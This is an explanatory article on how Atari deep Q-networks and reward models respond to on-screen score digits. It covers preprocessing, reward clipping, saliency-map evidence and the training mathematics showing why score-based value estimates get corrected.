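# On-screen score counters as value cues in Atari deep Q-networks

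## How does the score reach an Atari Q-network?

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen. It estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and the program playing the game normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers at DeepMind developed the method on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. These games have since become a standard test in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of them show the player's running score on the screen, so the digits are part of the network's input. In some games, the digits are highlighted in saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive.

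The score enters the system in two ways. The emulator returns the change in score to the training program, which uses it as the reward. The score is also drawn on the screen, so the network receives it as part of the picture.

### Two routes from one score

Nearly all of this research runs the games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a programming interface built on the Atari emulator Stella. Bellemare and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). At each step the agent sends a joystick action, and ALE returns a reward and an image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The console has no separate output for the score, so ALE needs code for each game to work it out. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this code analyses the frame and the console's memory to find the score, then converts it into a reward. The reward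 is typically the current score minus the score one step earlier, so it is zero when the score hasn't changed.

The score reaches the network as part of the screen image, without any special code. The game draws the digits for a human player, so they appear in the input alongside the paddles, cars and submarines. The network receives them only as patterns of light and dark, and nothing in the input marks them as a number or links them to the reward. Some research tools do separate the score from the objects vital to play. *OCAtari* (2023), which extracts lists of objects from Atari screens, classes the score and the remaining lives as display elements.

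The relation between the digits and the reward also varies from game to game. Pong shows a total for each player, and the agent receives a reward of −1 when its opponent scores, as Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex note in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017). In the racing game Enduro, the agent earns one point for each car it overtakes, according to Farama's *Enduro* page in the current ALE documentation. But the counter on Enduro's instrument panel starts at 200 on the first day of the race and drops by one with each car passed, as the blogger bythew3i explains in *Train AI to play Atari Enduro* (2019).

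### From the screen to a Q-value

Most later work copies the pipeline that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). For each pixel, the pipeline first takes the brighter of the values in the current and previous frames, because the console draws some objects only on alternate frames and they would otherwise flicker. It then converts the colours to greyscale using luminance and shrinks the whole image to 84 by 84 pixels, each covering about two and a half rows and two columns of the original. The score's digits remain in the smaller image, though they are coarser.

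The network receives four of these images at once, because a single image cannot show whether the ball in Breakout is rising or falling. The agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. The stack holds the last four frames on which it chose, which cover about a fifth of a second at 60 frames per second. Successive stacks overlap. If one holds images 1 to 4, the next holds images 2 to 5, as danieltakeshi (2016) explains in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*. When the score changes, the old and new totals therefore both appear in the input for three decisions, after which only the new total is left. The input contains no frame counter or list of past rewards, so the digits are often the most explicit record of what happened earlier in the game.

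Three convolutional layers process the stack by sliding small filters across it. The first layer's filters cover 8 by 8 pixels, or roughly 20 by 15 pixels of the original screen, about the size of a printed digit. Next, a fully connected layer of 512 units has a separate weight for every position, so the network can respond to a shape in the score area differently from the same shape in the middle of the playing field. The last layer outputs one Q-value for each of the game's 4 to 18 actions. DeepMind's released code, *DQN 3.0*, computes these values from the images alone, with no input for the reward.

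### The crop of 2013

For the first DQN, by contrast, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013) shrank the greyscale frame to 110 by 84 and then cut out an 84 by 84 square that "roughly captures the playing area". They cropped because their graphics-card code expected square images, and they did not mention the score as a reason.

The crop keeps the full width but discards 26 of the 110 rows, equivalent to about 50 of the original 210. The paper does not give the crop's exact position, and people who rebuilt the system guessed differently. One reimplementation, *ale.py*, removes 18 rows from the top and 8 from the bottom, or about 34 and 15 rows of the original screen. Another, described in *Changes on my fork*, keeps the bottom 84 rows, so all 26 discarded rows come from the top.

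The difference between the two versions of the crop hardly matters for most of the seven games in the 2013 paper. Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Beam Rider all show the score along the top edge, and either version removes it. In Breakout, the paddle moves along the bottom of the screen, and an 84-row window that includes it cannot also reach the digits. Enduro's counter is instead at the lower right, where a cut at the top doesn't remove it, so it was most likely part of the 2013 network's input.

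The 2015 version dropped the crop and resized the whole screen to the square, so the score was again part of the input. danieltakeshi found this "a bit odd" and would have expected the score to be removed. The released code confirms that nothing is cropped, since its scaling step converts and resizes the full frame. By default, the *Atari Wrappers* in Stable-Baselines3, a current software library, also resize the frame to 84 by 84, following the 2015 paper.

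Comparing the two papers cannot isolate the effect of the on-screen score, because more changed between them than whether the digits were hidden, as in 2013, or visible, as in 2015. The 2015 network also had an extra convolutional layer and twice as many units in its fully connected layer, trained on 50 million frames instead of 10 million, and used a new method of stabilising the learning. Any of these changes could account for better play.

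### What the network learns to predict

A Q-value is a forecast of future reward. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the *return* from that step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Mnih and colleagues (2015) set it to 0.99. A reward 100 decisions away then counts for about 37 percent of its face value, and 100 decisions take less than seven seconds of play. The forecast mostly concerns the near future. It leaves out the past altogether: points that are already on the display form no part of the return.

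Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, where the state is the stack of four images. V(s), the value of the state, is the expected return from s when the agent chooses actions in its usual way. If the agent always takes the best action, V(s) equals the largest Q-value in that state. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

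The network learns these forecasts from its own later forecasts. After each step the training program stores the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′ in a large memory. It then draws stored steps at random and computes a target for each:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the network's weights, which the program refreshes at intervals so the target y doesn't shift with every update. If the episode ended at that step, the target is just r. The program then adjusts the current weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to y.

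The reward appears only in this formula, so it shapes the weights during training and has no effect afterward. If the emulator stopped returning rewards, a fully trained DQN would play exactly as before. The score digits, however, are part of the input during both training and play. They show the points from an action only in the next state, s′, whose Q-values estimate the rewards from then on.

How the training program defines an episode also affects what the digits can mean. In games with several lives, the program treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode. Roderick and colleagues compared training with and without this rule and found that with it, early learning was faster in Breakout and results were clearly better throughout training in Seaquest. But the game continues after a lost life, with the score intact and, in Breakout, the broken bricks still missing. An episode can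 therefore begin with a few hundred points already on the screen.

### Why 7 points count as 1

Some Atari games award points one at a time and others by the thousand. To use the same learning rate for all of them, both DQN papers clip rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and leaving zero unchanged. Mnih and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. Machado and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), mention another approach, in which agents divide every reward by the size of the first one they receive.

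Clipping makes the rewards the network trains on differ from the points shown on the screen. In Breakout, for example, a brick's reward depends on its colour, according to Farama's documentation: bricks in the lowest two rows are worth 1 point, those in the middle two rows 4, and those in the top two rows 7. If the display reads 42 and the ball hits a 7-point brick, the display moves to 49 and the emulator returns 7, but the training program stores 1. It would also store 1 for a 1-point brick. Clearing a full wall of 108 bricks raises the display by 432, while the clipped rewards add up to 108. The clipped total can't be calculated from the display alone, since a display of 28 could mean 28 bricks worth 1 point each or four worth 7.

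Even a network that read the on-screen digits perfectly would get the score in game points, while its value estimates are in clipped rewards. In one Breakout game that Mnih and colleagues (2015) plotted, the estimated value was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks and passed 23 once the ball had broken through to the top of the wall. These values are discounted counts of the bricks still to be broken. In Enduro, each overtaken car is worth one point, so clipping does not create this mismatch.

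### Splitting value from advantage

Some of the evidence on the digits comes from a modified Q-network that estimates value and advantage separately. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept DQN's convolutional layers but divided the rest of the network into two branches. The value stream puts out one number for the state, and the advantage stream puts out one number per action. A final step combines them:

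Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − mean of A(s, a′) over all actions a′)

If the network simply added V and A, neither would have a definite meaning, because the network could raise V by any amount and lower every A by the same amount without changing any Q-value. Subtracting the mean makes the bracket average to zero across the actions, so V is the average of the Q-values. This is not quite the V defined above, which is the largest Q-value for an agent that always takes the best action. Wang and colleagues accepted the discrepancy because training was more stable.

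The value stream adds the same amount to every action's Q-value, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest. If the digits affected only this stream, changing them on the screen of a trained agent would change its forecasts but not its play. They could still influence what the agent learns, because the training targets contain the forecasts. A visible quantity can strongly affect the forecasts and barely affect the choice of action, because the part of a Q-value shared by all actions can be much larger than the differences between actions. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 for a network without the split, while the average gap between the best action and the next best was 0.04.

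### Three things the digits could be doing

The digits might work as a reward signal, with the network treating a rise in the score as rewarding in itself. If so, raising the digits without changing the game should raise the Q-values and draw the agent towards whatever changes the digits. They might instead work as a progress clock, showing how far an episode has gone without affecting what comes next. In that case, altering them should shift the Q-values towards those usual at the stage of the game they indicate, and another visible sign of progress should work just as well. Or they might be a state feature, carrying information about future reward that the rest of the input lacks. Then, in games where the score affects what happens next, an agent trained without the digits should predict future reward less accurately, however long it trains.

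## What do saliency maps show about the score?

Saliency maps for trained agents playing Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and other Atari games show that several agents' estimates of the state's value change when the pixels of the displayed score change. It is much harder to tell from the maps how a network uses the digits, because it would be sensitive to them whether it used them as a reward signal, a progress clock or a state feature.

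### Four kinds of map

The simplest kind uses a gradient. Wang and colleagues took a trained dueling network and a single input s, and calculated the derivative of the value stream's output with respect to every pixel:

|∇ₛ V(s; θ)|

Each entry gives the rate at which V would change if its pixel became slightly brighter. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that would raise V looks the same on the map as one that would lower it equally fast. For the advantage stream, Wang and colleagues took the gradient of A(s, a) for the action with the highest advantage. Both maps have the same dimensions as the input, so they could overlay them in red on the greyscale frames.

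An ordinary DQN has no separate output for V, so a gradient map of it has to start from the Q-values. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as approximating the network near a given state with a linear function, Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b. A pixel's saliency is then the size of its weight in w.

Blurring is an alternative. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret, and measured instead what happens when part of the frame becomes less distinct. Their agents used A3C, an actor-critic method: one part of the network's output (the actor) gives a probability for each action, and another (the critic) estimates V. For a location (i, j) on the frame I, they made a new frame

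I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where B is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft-edged spot centred on (i, j) with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one smudge, roughly the size of a printed digit or a little larger. They gave the network this frame in place of the newest one and recorded

S(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the gaps. A second map, for the actor, uses the change in the action outputs.

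Masking is similar, but covers part of the screen with a constant colour. One version, occlusion sensitivity, moves a small square across the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls at each position. An object saliency map is made by covering one whole object at a time, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, which gives one number per object. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the computation required grows with the number of objects.

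These three methods work on already trained agents. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built the map into the agent. Its convolutional layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, one for roughly every 8 by 8 pixels, and describe each cell with two lists of numbers, a key and the cell's contents. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, produces four queries. The agent compares each query with every cell's key and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then sums the cells' contents using these weights and passes only the sums to the part that chooses actions and estimates V.

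The map is the set of weights. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the agent's decisions. Mott and colleagues checked this by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, and the agent played four games about as well as before. Other teams have built similar modules into more standard agents. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) describes one that did not reduce performance, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several more, including a region-sensitive version of Rainbow, a successor to DQN.

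### Score pixels in value maps

Wang and colleagues published saliency maps for two moments in Enduro. At the first, no car was close. The value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, particularly near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was sensitive to very little on the screen, because it hardly mattered which way the agent steered. At the second moment, a car was directly ahead, and the advantage stream responded to it.

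The digits' effect through the value stream shifts the forecasts for all actions equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the evidence comes from two moments in one game, Enduro, which is unusual because its counter shows how many cars the player still has to pass.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied ordinary DQNs on more games. They overlaid the gradients of the estimated value on frames from several games, found strong gradients on the score digits, and concluded that DQN bases its estimates on these pixels. They worried about overfitting, for instance when an agent clears Breakout's first wall and meets a second one with a score it has rarely seen. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels but did not do so. This is the most direct saliency evidence for standard DQNs, but it consists only of example frames, and they did not report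 how much of the total gradient fell on the digits or how often.

Mott and colleagues trained their attention agent on 57 games with IMPALA, an actor-critic system that runs many copies of a game in parallel. They listed the score among the usual targets of attention, along with the player, enemies and power-ups, and called it an important factor in calculating the value function. They didn't test that claim, which *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) includes in its survey of interpretations based on saliency maps. The attention weights don't establish it either, because the same recurrent network produces both the action probabilities and the value estimate V, and a high weight on the score doesn't show which of the two depends on it. In Enduro, for example, one of the agent's four queries mostly followed the player's own car and the score. The car clearly matters for steering, but it is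 unclear whether the score does.

In a separate test in the same paper, Mott and colleagues did distinguish the two outputs. They applied the blur method to a frame of Ms. Pac-Man, once for the action probabilities and once for V, in the attention agent and in a baseline agent without attention. For the action probabilities, both agents were mainly sensitive to the area around Pac-Man. For V, the baseline was mostly sensitive to the score, while the attention agent was sensitive to the paths Pac-Man might take through the maze.

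As in Enduro, the baseline's maps show that the score matters for the value of the state, while the action depends on what is near the player. The attention agent did not show this pattern in the same game. Memory may explain the difference. The baseline was a feedforward network with no memory of earlier steps, so the digits were among its few signs of what had happened before. The attention agent had a recurrent memory and also received the previous reward as an input. However, the two agents also differed in other ways, and the published comparison is a single example.

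The most striking saliency map of the score comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which used blurring on reward models. These models do not play the game but learn to predict the reward for a step from the frames. In Seaquest, the score display affected the prediction most consistently, while in Breakout the ball did. A reward model can clearly use the score display, since it changes when points arrive. A Q-network predicts the rewards still to come, so the Seaquest result does not carry over to it.

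### One Q-value, two kinds of information

A saliency map of a Q-value can mislead in a way that a map of V does not, because each Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action. Suppose that covering the score lowers the Q-value of moving left from 12 to 10. If the Q-values of all the other actions also fall by 2, the agent will still choose the same action. The map for "move left" will still show a bright score, and a reader could easily conclude that the agent moved left because of the score.

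*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five ways of making saliency maps for DQNs trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The rewards in training were score changes, rescaled instead of clipped. The first two methods are occlusion and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. LIME and RISE hide many parts of the frame in different combinations and estimate from the results how much each part contributes. The fifth method, SARFA, highlights pixels that affect the chosen action in particular. The other four methods regularly highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did.

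The difference follows from how SARFA treats the Q-values. It first converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′. If a pixel adds the same amount c to every Q-value, the top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by exp(c), and the probabilities stay the same. SARFA therefore gives no saliency to a pixel that affects only the value of the state. The pattern in the maps is what one would expect if the digits changed the DQNs' forecasts but had little effect on which action came out on top. It rests on visual inspection, though, because Huber and colleagues did not measure the saliency of the score region separately.

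They did measure how well whole maps identified the important pixels. Starting from a completely covered frame, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the image, with the most salient pixels first. After each step they recorded the Q-value and the advantage of the action that the agent had originally chosen. A good map should bring these numbers back quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The results for Ms. Pac-Man, averaged over 1,000 states, were:

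| Order in which pixels were uncovered | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, random-noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| SARFA map | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

With a black cover, occlusion was better at finding the pixels that affected the Q-value, and SARFA was better at finding those that affected the advantage. This supports reading the score as a cue to the value of the state. But the results varied widely between states, and when the cover was random noise instead of black, both kinds of map did worse than a random order at restoring the Q-value. Occlusion's result on the noise test recovered to 2.98 when Huber and colleagues made its maps with grey squares instead of black ones, so a saliency map partly depends on how the researcher hid the pixels.

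### The hint-pixel control

A score that appears bright on a saliency map is easier to trust if the same method can find a small patch of pixels that a network is known to use. Greydanus and colleagues tested this in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action by lighting one pixel in a row at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. A control group received random values in the same pixels, so its agents could succeed only by using the game itself.

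After 3 million frames, both groups scored at least as well as the human baseline, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the blur maps clearly showed that the agents with real hints were sensitive to the hint pixels, while the control agents were sensitive to features of the game.

The test is useful here because the hints were small, fixed in position and near the top edge, much like the score in many Atari games. It shows that blurring can detect a network's reliance on such a patch. The control group shows that saliency maps do not highlight pixels in that position merely because they are there. However, the hints revealed the correct action, while the score seems to affect mainly the value, and the agents learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

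Greydanus and colleagues cropped the input to an 80 by 80 square around the playing area, which cuts off much of the score display in games that show it at the top. Their saliency maps of ordinary agents therefore can't be used as evidence that the score is unimportant.

Huber and colleagues later found a weakness in the blur method. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This should greatly change any map that reflects what the network has learned. The blur maps changed relatively little when only the output layer was random, even though that layer determines the Q-values. They changed much more when Huber and colleagues based them on the chosen action alone instead of all actions together. The Ms. Pac-Man value maps of Mott and colleagues use the single output V, so this weakness probably affects them less.

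### Sensitivity before and during training

A network might respond to score digits simply because they are bright, sharp-edged shapes, usually on a plain background. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, made blur maps of agents trained with PPO, another actor-critic method, on six Atari games. Maps of agents trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of 0.92, so they were not just noise. But untrained networks were already sensitive to conspicuous features of the image. A bright score on a trained agent's map is therefore stronger evidence if the score was darker on the same network's map before training.

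Guo and colleagues also found that agents' sensitivity to the number of lives left in Breakout depended on the discount factor. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9 were mainly sensitive to the ball, those at 0.99 to both the ball and the number of lives, and those at 0.9999, where rewards thousands of steps away still count, mainly to the number of lives. Lives determine how long the game can continue, so they help predict distant rewards. The score has no such obvious role in Breakout, but the result shows that a counter can become important to a network because of what the network is trained to predict.

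Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked agents' attention to the on-screen score during training. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a range of possible returns), and the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. Their main maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer, back to the pixels. They added up the relevance of the pixels in each object, such as the ball, paddle, bricks and score, over the same 50 inputs each time.

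In Breakout, the score's share of the relevance fell early in training with all four algorithms, before the agents had improved much, while the shares of the ball and paddle rose. The early changes were similar in the other three games. Later, DQN and QR-DQN came to depend strongly on the bricks, which reached about 60 percent of the relevance and left at most 40 percent for the ball, paddle and score together.

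So the digits were already salient early in training, and their share of the saliency did not grow as the agents learned to play. At least some of that early saliency probably came from their appearance. This does not contradict the gradient maps of Zahavy and colleagues, because a share can fall when other objects become more important, and a smaller share isn't zero. The method used by Beylier and colleagues may also underestimate the score's influence, because it passes relevance back only through positive contributions. If a high score lowered a network's forecast, the units that detected it could receive little relevance even though the forecast depended on them.

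Beylier and colleagues compared saliency methods on A2C agents playing their own version of Pong. Gradients, averaged gradients and blurring all put more saliency on the agent's displayed score than relevance propagation did. The researchers suggest that the first three methods produce less sharp maps, so saliency from the paddle spills onto the score when the paddle is near the top wall. More than 60 percent of the saliency in those maps fell on the background, which makes some spillover likely. Blurry maps are therefore unreliable for score digits next to a moving object.

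*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) used gradient maps to study PPO agents on the procedurally generated games of the Procgen benchmark. The maps do not cover Atari games, so they provide no evidence about Atari's displayed score.

### What a bright digit leaves open

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in pixel brightness, but a change in the score changes some pixels by a large amount. When a 3 becomes an 8, some dark pixels turn fully bright at once. Suppose a pixel with brightness x, between 0 and 1, adds 10 · max(0, x − 0.5) to V. Units in a DQN have this kind of threshold. At x = 0.2 the gradient is zero, so the pixel is dark on the map, yet lighting it fully would raise V by 5. A pixel can also be bright on the map but have little effect on V, because its gradient is steep at first and levels off after a tiny change.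 The map therefore doesn't measure the difference in V between a score of 30 and a score of 80.

Blurring and masking make larger changes, but the results are not scores either. The network's training frames never included a smudged 3 or a black rectangle. If V drops a lot, the network may have lost information it was using, or the unfamiliar image may have distorted its estimate. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring partly because a solid square adds new edges and colours to the frame. Blurring a digit adds less, but it still doesn't show what the network would predict if the screen showed a different, legible number.

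Saliency maps also don't show whether a higher score raises or lowers the network's value estimate, because gradient maps usually show absolute values and the blur method squares the difference. A network whose estimate rises with the score would have the same map as one whose estimate falls. A rising estimate would fit some versions of the reward-signal account, while a falling estimate would fit the use of the score as a progress clock in a game where rewards run out.

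Discarding the sign by taking absolute values also hides whether the network responds to the total score or to a change in it. Just after the agent scores, a DQN's input includes both the old and the new digits, in different frames. A network that detected the change would tend to have gradients of opposite sign on the old and new digits, while one that responded to the total would tend to have gradients of the same sign in every frame.

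Finally, a network can be sensitive to the score without needing it. In Breakout, the missing bricks also show how far the game has progressed. If a network used the digits for this, its saliency map would highlight the score, but the same network trained without the digits might learn to use the bricks and predict future rewards just as well. The map cannot show this, because it only describes the cues that the trained network uses.

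## Do the digits work as a reward signal?

A DQN's reward comes from the emulator, not from the screen, but the network could still learn to give higher Q-values to any screen that shows a higher score. DQN training discourages this, because the updates tend to remove any part of a Q-value that later rewards don't support. Reward models instead predict the immediate reward, and at least one relied heavily on the score display.

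### Points already scored

Let Sₜ be the score in the newest image of the state sₜ. The reward rₜ for the agent's next action arrives together with the next image, which in the simplest case already shows the new score, Sₜ + rₜ. If the game starts from zero, then before any clipping

Sₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁

The displayed score is the sum of the rewards before rₜ, and the return that a Q-value estimates starts at rₜ, so no reward appears in both. Suppose the display in Seaquest reads 100 and a torpedo is about to hit a shark worth 20 points. The Q-values in that state include the coming reward. One step later the display reads 120 and the Q-values no longer include that reward, so they tend to drop as the score rises.

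In their 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues plotted this pattern for 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimated value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its original level once the enemy was gone, although the agent had gained points. The plot shows that a sensible value estimate can end up where it began while the score rises. It doesn't show how a network responds to the digits, because the 2013 crop removed Seaquest's score from the input.

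### What the updates do to a value based on the score

Suppose that a network nevertheless valued the score as such, with an estimate proportional to the number on the display:

V = cS

A simple game shows what training would do to this estimate. Each point is worth 1, the game never ends, and the agent scores at an average rate of 0.05 points per step, whatever the display reads. The agent's behaviour is fixed, so V can stand in for the largest Q-value in the training target. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update error (the target minus the current estimate) is

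r + 0.99 · c(S + r) − cS

The S + r in the middle is the score on the next screen. Replacing r with its average of 0.05 gives the expected error:

0.05(1 + 0.99c) − 0.01cS

A positive error means that training raises the estimate, and a negative one means that training lowers it. The correct value is the same at every score, because the agent always has the same prospects: 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. For c = 0.01, the results are:

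| Displayed score | Estimate | Correct value | Expected update error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | +0.0505 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | +0.0405 |
| 505 | 5.05 | 5 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | −0.0495 |

The error is zero only near a score of 505. Below that, training pushes the estimate up, and above it, training pushes the estimate down. No single value of c gets rid of the error at every score. But a real network can also add a constant, so that V = b + cS, and the expected error becomes

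0.05(1 + 0.99c) − 0.01(b + cS)

This is zero at every score only if c = 0 and b = 5. Training therefore pushes the network towards a constant value of 5, regardless of the digits.

The discount factor is the main reason a high score on the screen can't sustain a high value estimate by itself. On a step without points, the display stays the same and the reward is zero, so the target is only 99 percent of the current estimate. An estimate of 10 can hold steady only if the agent scores an average of 0.1 points per step.

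The same calculation suggests that a network might temporarily assign higher values to higher scores. Estimates usually start near zero, so in this game the early errors are positive. In a simple linear network, each positive error increases the weights on all active inputs, including the score. Later errors would move the value from the score to the constant. This would fit Beylier and colleagues' finding that the score's share of the relevance fell early in training, although the digits' brightness could also explain why that share started high.

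The argument has two limits. First, it applies only to scores that occur in training, because the updates don't correct estimates for screens the agent never reaches. If the agent's best game ended at 800, the network could give a far too high value to a screen showing 5,000. Second, the argument assumes that the agent's prospects don't depend on the score. In real games they often do, and then c need not be zero. Its sign and size would depend on the rewards still to come, so in a game where rewards run out, a higher score would lower the estimate.

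### When a moving counter predicts more reward

A change in the digits can be informative even when the total is not. The stack of images briefly holds both the old score and the new one, so the network can detect that the agent has just scored. If points arrive independently of each other, detecting one doesn't help predict the next. If the network still added 0.5 to its estimate whenever the digits had just changed, it would count part of the last point twice, once as a reward and once as predicted future reward, and the updates would remove the extra 0.5.

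But points often come in bursts. In Breakout, a ball that gets above the wall can break many bricks in quick succession. A recent change in the digits is then a sign of more reward soon, though the ball's position gives the same information.

A clearer exception would be a bonus that the game counts up on the screen. Suppose a bonus takes 20 decisions to pay out, with the score rising at each one. After clipping, each rise is worth 1, and the discounted value at the start of the count is

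(1 − 0.99²⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 18.2

The discounted return is about 9.6 halfway through the count and 1 at the last rise. If the game added the same bonus in a single step, the clipped reward would be 1. A network that had learned to recognise the count would be correct to raise its predicted return when the digits began to move.

Seaquest is a possible example. The player controls a submarine, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The Seaquest documentation for Gym, a software library for running these games, lists bonus points for the oxygen left when the submarine surfaces and 50 points or more for each rescued diver. It doesn't specify whether the game adds these points all at once or counts them up. The moving counter would predict more reward only in the second case. Even then, the network would be responding to the movement of the digits, so a count from 200 to 400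 would be as good a sign as one from 9,200 to 9,400. The network could also predict the bonus from the submarine's position at the surface.

Seaquest also links the total to later points through the value of its enemies. According to Gym, enemies start at 20 points each and gain 10 each time the player surfaces with six divers, up to a maximum of 90. An agent with a high score is therefore likely to earn more game points per hit. Clipping removes this advantage because a hit counts as 1 whatever its point value.

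### Reward models that use the score

The timing is different for a reward model, which predicts the reward that came with the frame it receives. In many games, the on-screen score in that frame already reflects the reward.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell tested such models in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They collected games from an expert agent and trained convolutional networks to reproduce the emulator's reward, which was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise. Each network received the same kind of input as a DQN, but only for the state after the action, s′, and predicted the reward for the step that led there.

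In Seaquest, the display shows the new score in s′. The stack also contains earlier frames with the old score, so the network can determine the reward by detecting whether the digits have changed. It doesn't have to read the digits or compare their values. This explains why the score was the most consistently salient part of the screen for the Seaquest model.

The Breakout model relied mostly on the ball, even though Breakout also shows a score. Michaud and colleagues traced the difference to a delay in Breakout's display, where the digits change one step after the emulator returns the reward. When the model should output 1, the screen still shows the old score, and when the digits change, the correct output is usually 0 again. The ball's position and direction are therefore better evidence of a reward than the digits.

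This lag makes little difference to the argument about Q-values. With a one-step delay, the displayed score still rises by an average of 0.05 per step in the simple game, so the expected update error at a given displayed score is the same. A network that detected points from changes in the digits would detect them later.

To check the saliency maps, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen and ran the trained models again. The Breakout model's output didn't change, and the model still predicted rewards at the right times. The Seaquest model's output became much noisier. This test is stronger evidence than the maps alone because it shows that the Seaquest model needed the display to predict rewards accurately. The researchers didn't replace the score with other digits, so the test doesn't show whether the model used anything beyond a change in the pixels.

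They also trained PPO agents on the learned rewards for 10 million steps and measured how many points the agents earned in the real game. The reward models had all learned with the score visible.

| Game | Agent's return, score visible | Agent's return, score removed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 141.9 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | 712 | 540 |

The return fell by 24 percent in Seaquest, where the reward model had become noisy, and by 37 percent in Breakout, where it still worked, so the quality of the reward model can't explain the whole pattern. Removing the score also changes the agent's own input, and agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score. Michaud and colleagues concluded more generally that a large change in a reward model's output need not ruin the resulting behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

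They recommended removing the score when testing reward-learning methods on Atari, since a model that can see it may learn very little about the game. Researchers still train reward predictors on these games. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes a separate predictor for each game, used alongside a world model, a network that generates imagined play. The predictor classifies the clipped reward as −1, 0 or 1, and its inputs include past observations and rewards. If those observations show the score, the predictor can also infer rewards from it without learning much about the game.

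### Hiding the score from reward models

Some researchers were already hiding the score before those tests. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without the emulator's reward. A person, or a program standing in for one, compared two clips of play lasting 1.7 seconds each and chose the better one. A reward model r̂ learned from these choices, and an A2C agent learned from the reward model. The model's predicted probability that clip 1 would win was

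exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / (exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2))

The program that stood in for a person always chose the clip with more reward. A model could predict its choices by outputting 1 whenever the digits changed. If they changed three times in clip 1 and once in clip 2, the formula would give clip 1 a probability of e³ / (e³ + e), or 88 percent. Such a model would have learned to detect changes in the counter without learning to recognize submarines or bricks.

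Christiano and colleagues wanted the reward model to infer the reward from game events, so they covered the score with black in all seven games. They also covered the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. The agent received the same images, so it had no score display either.

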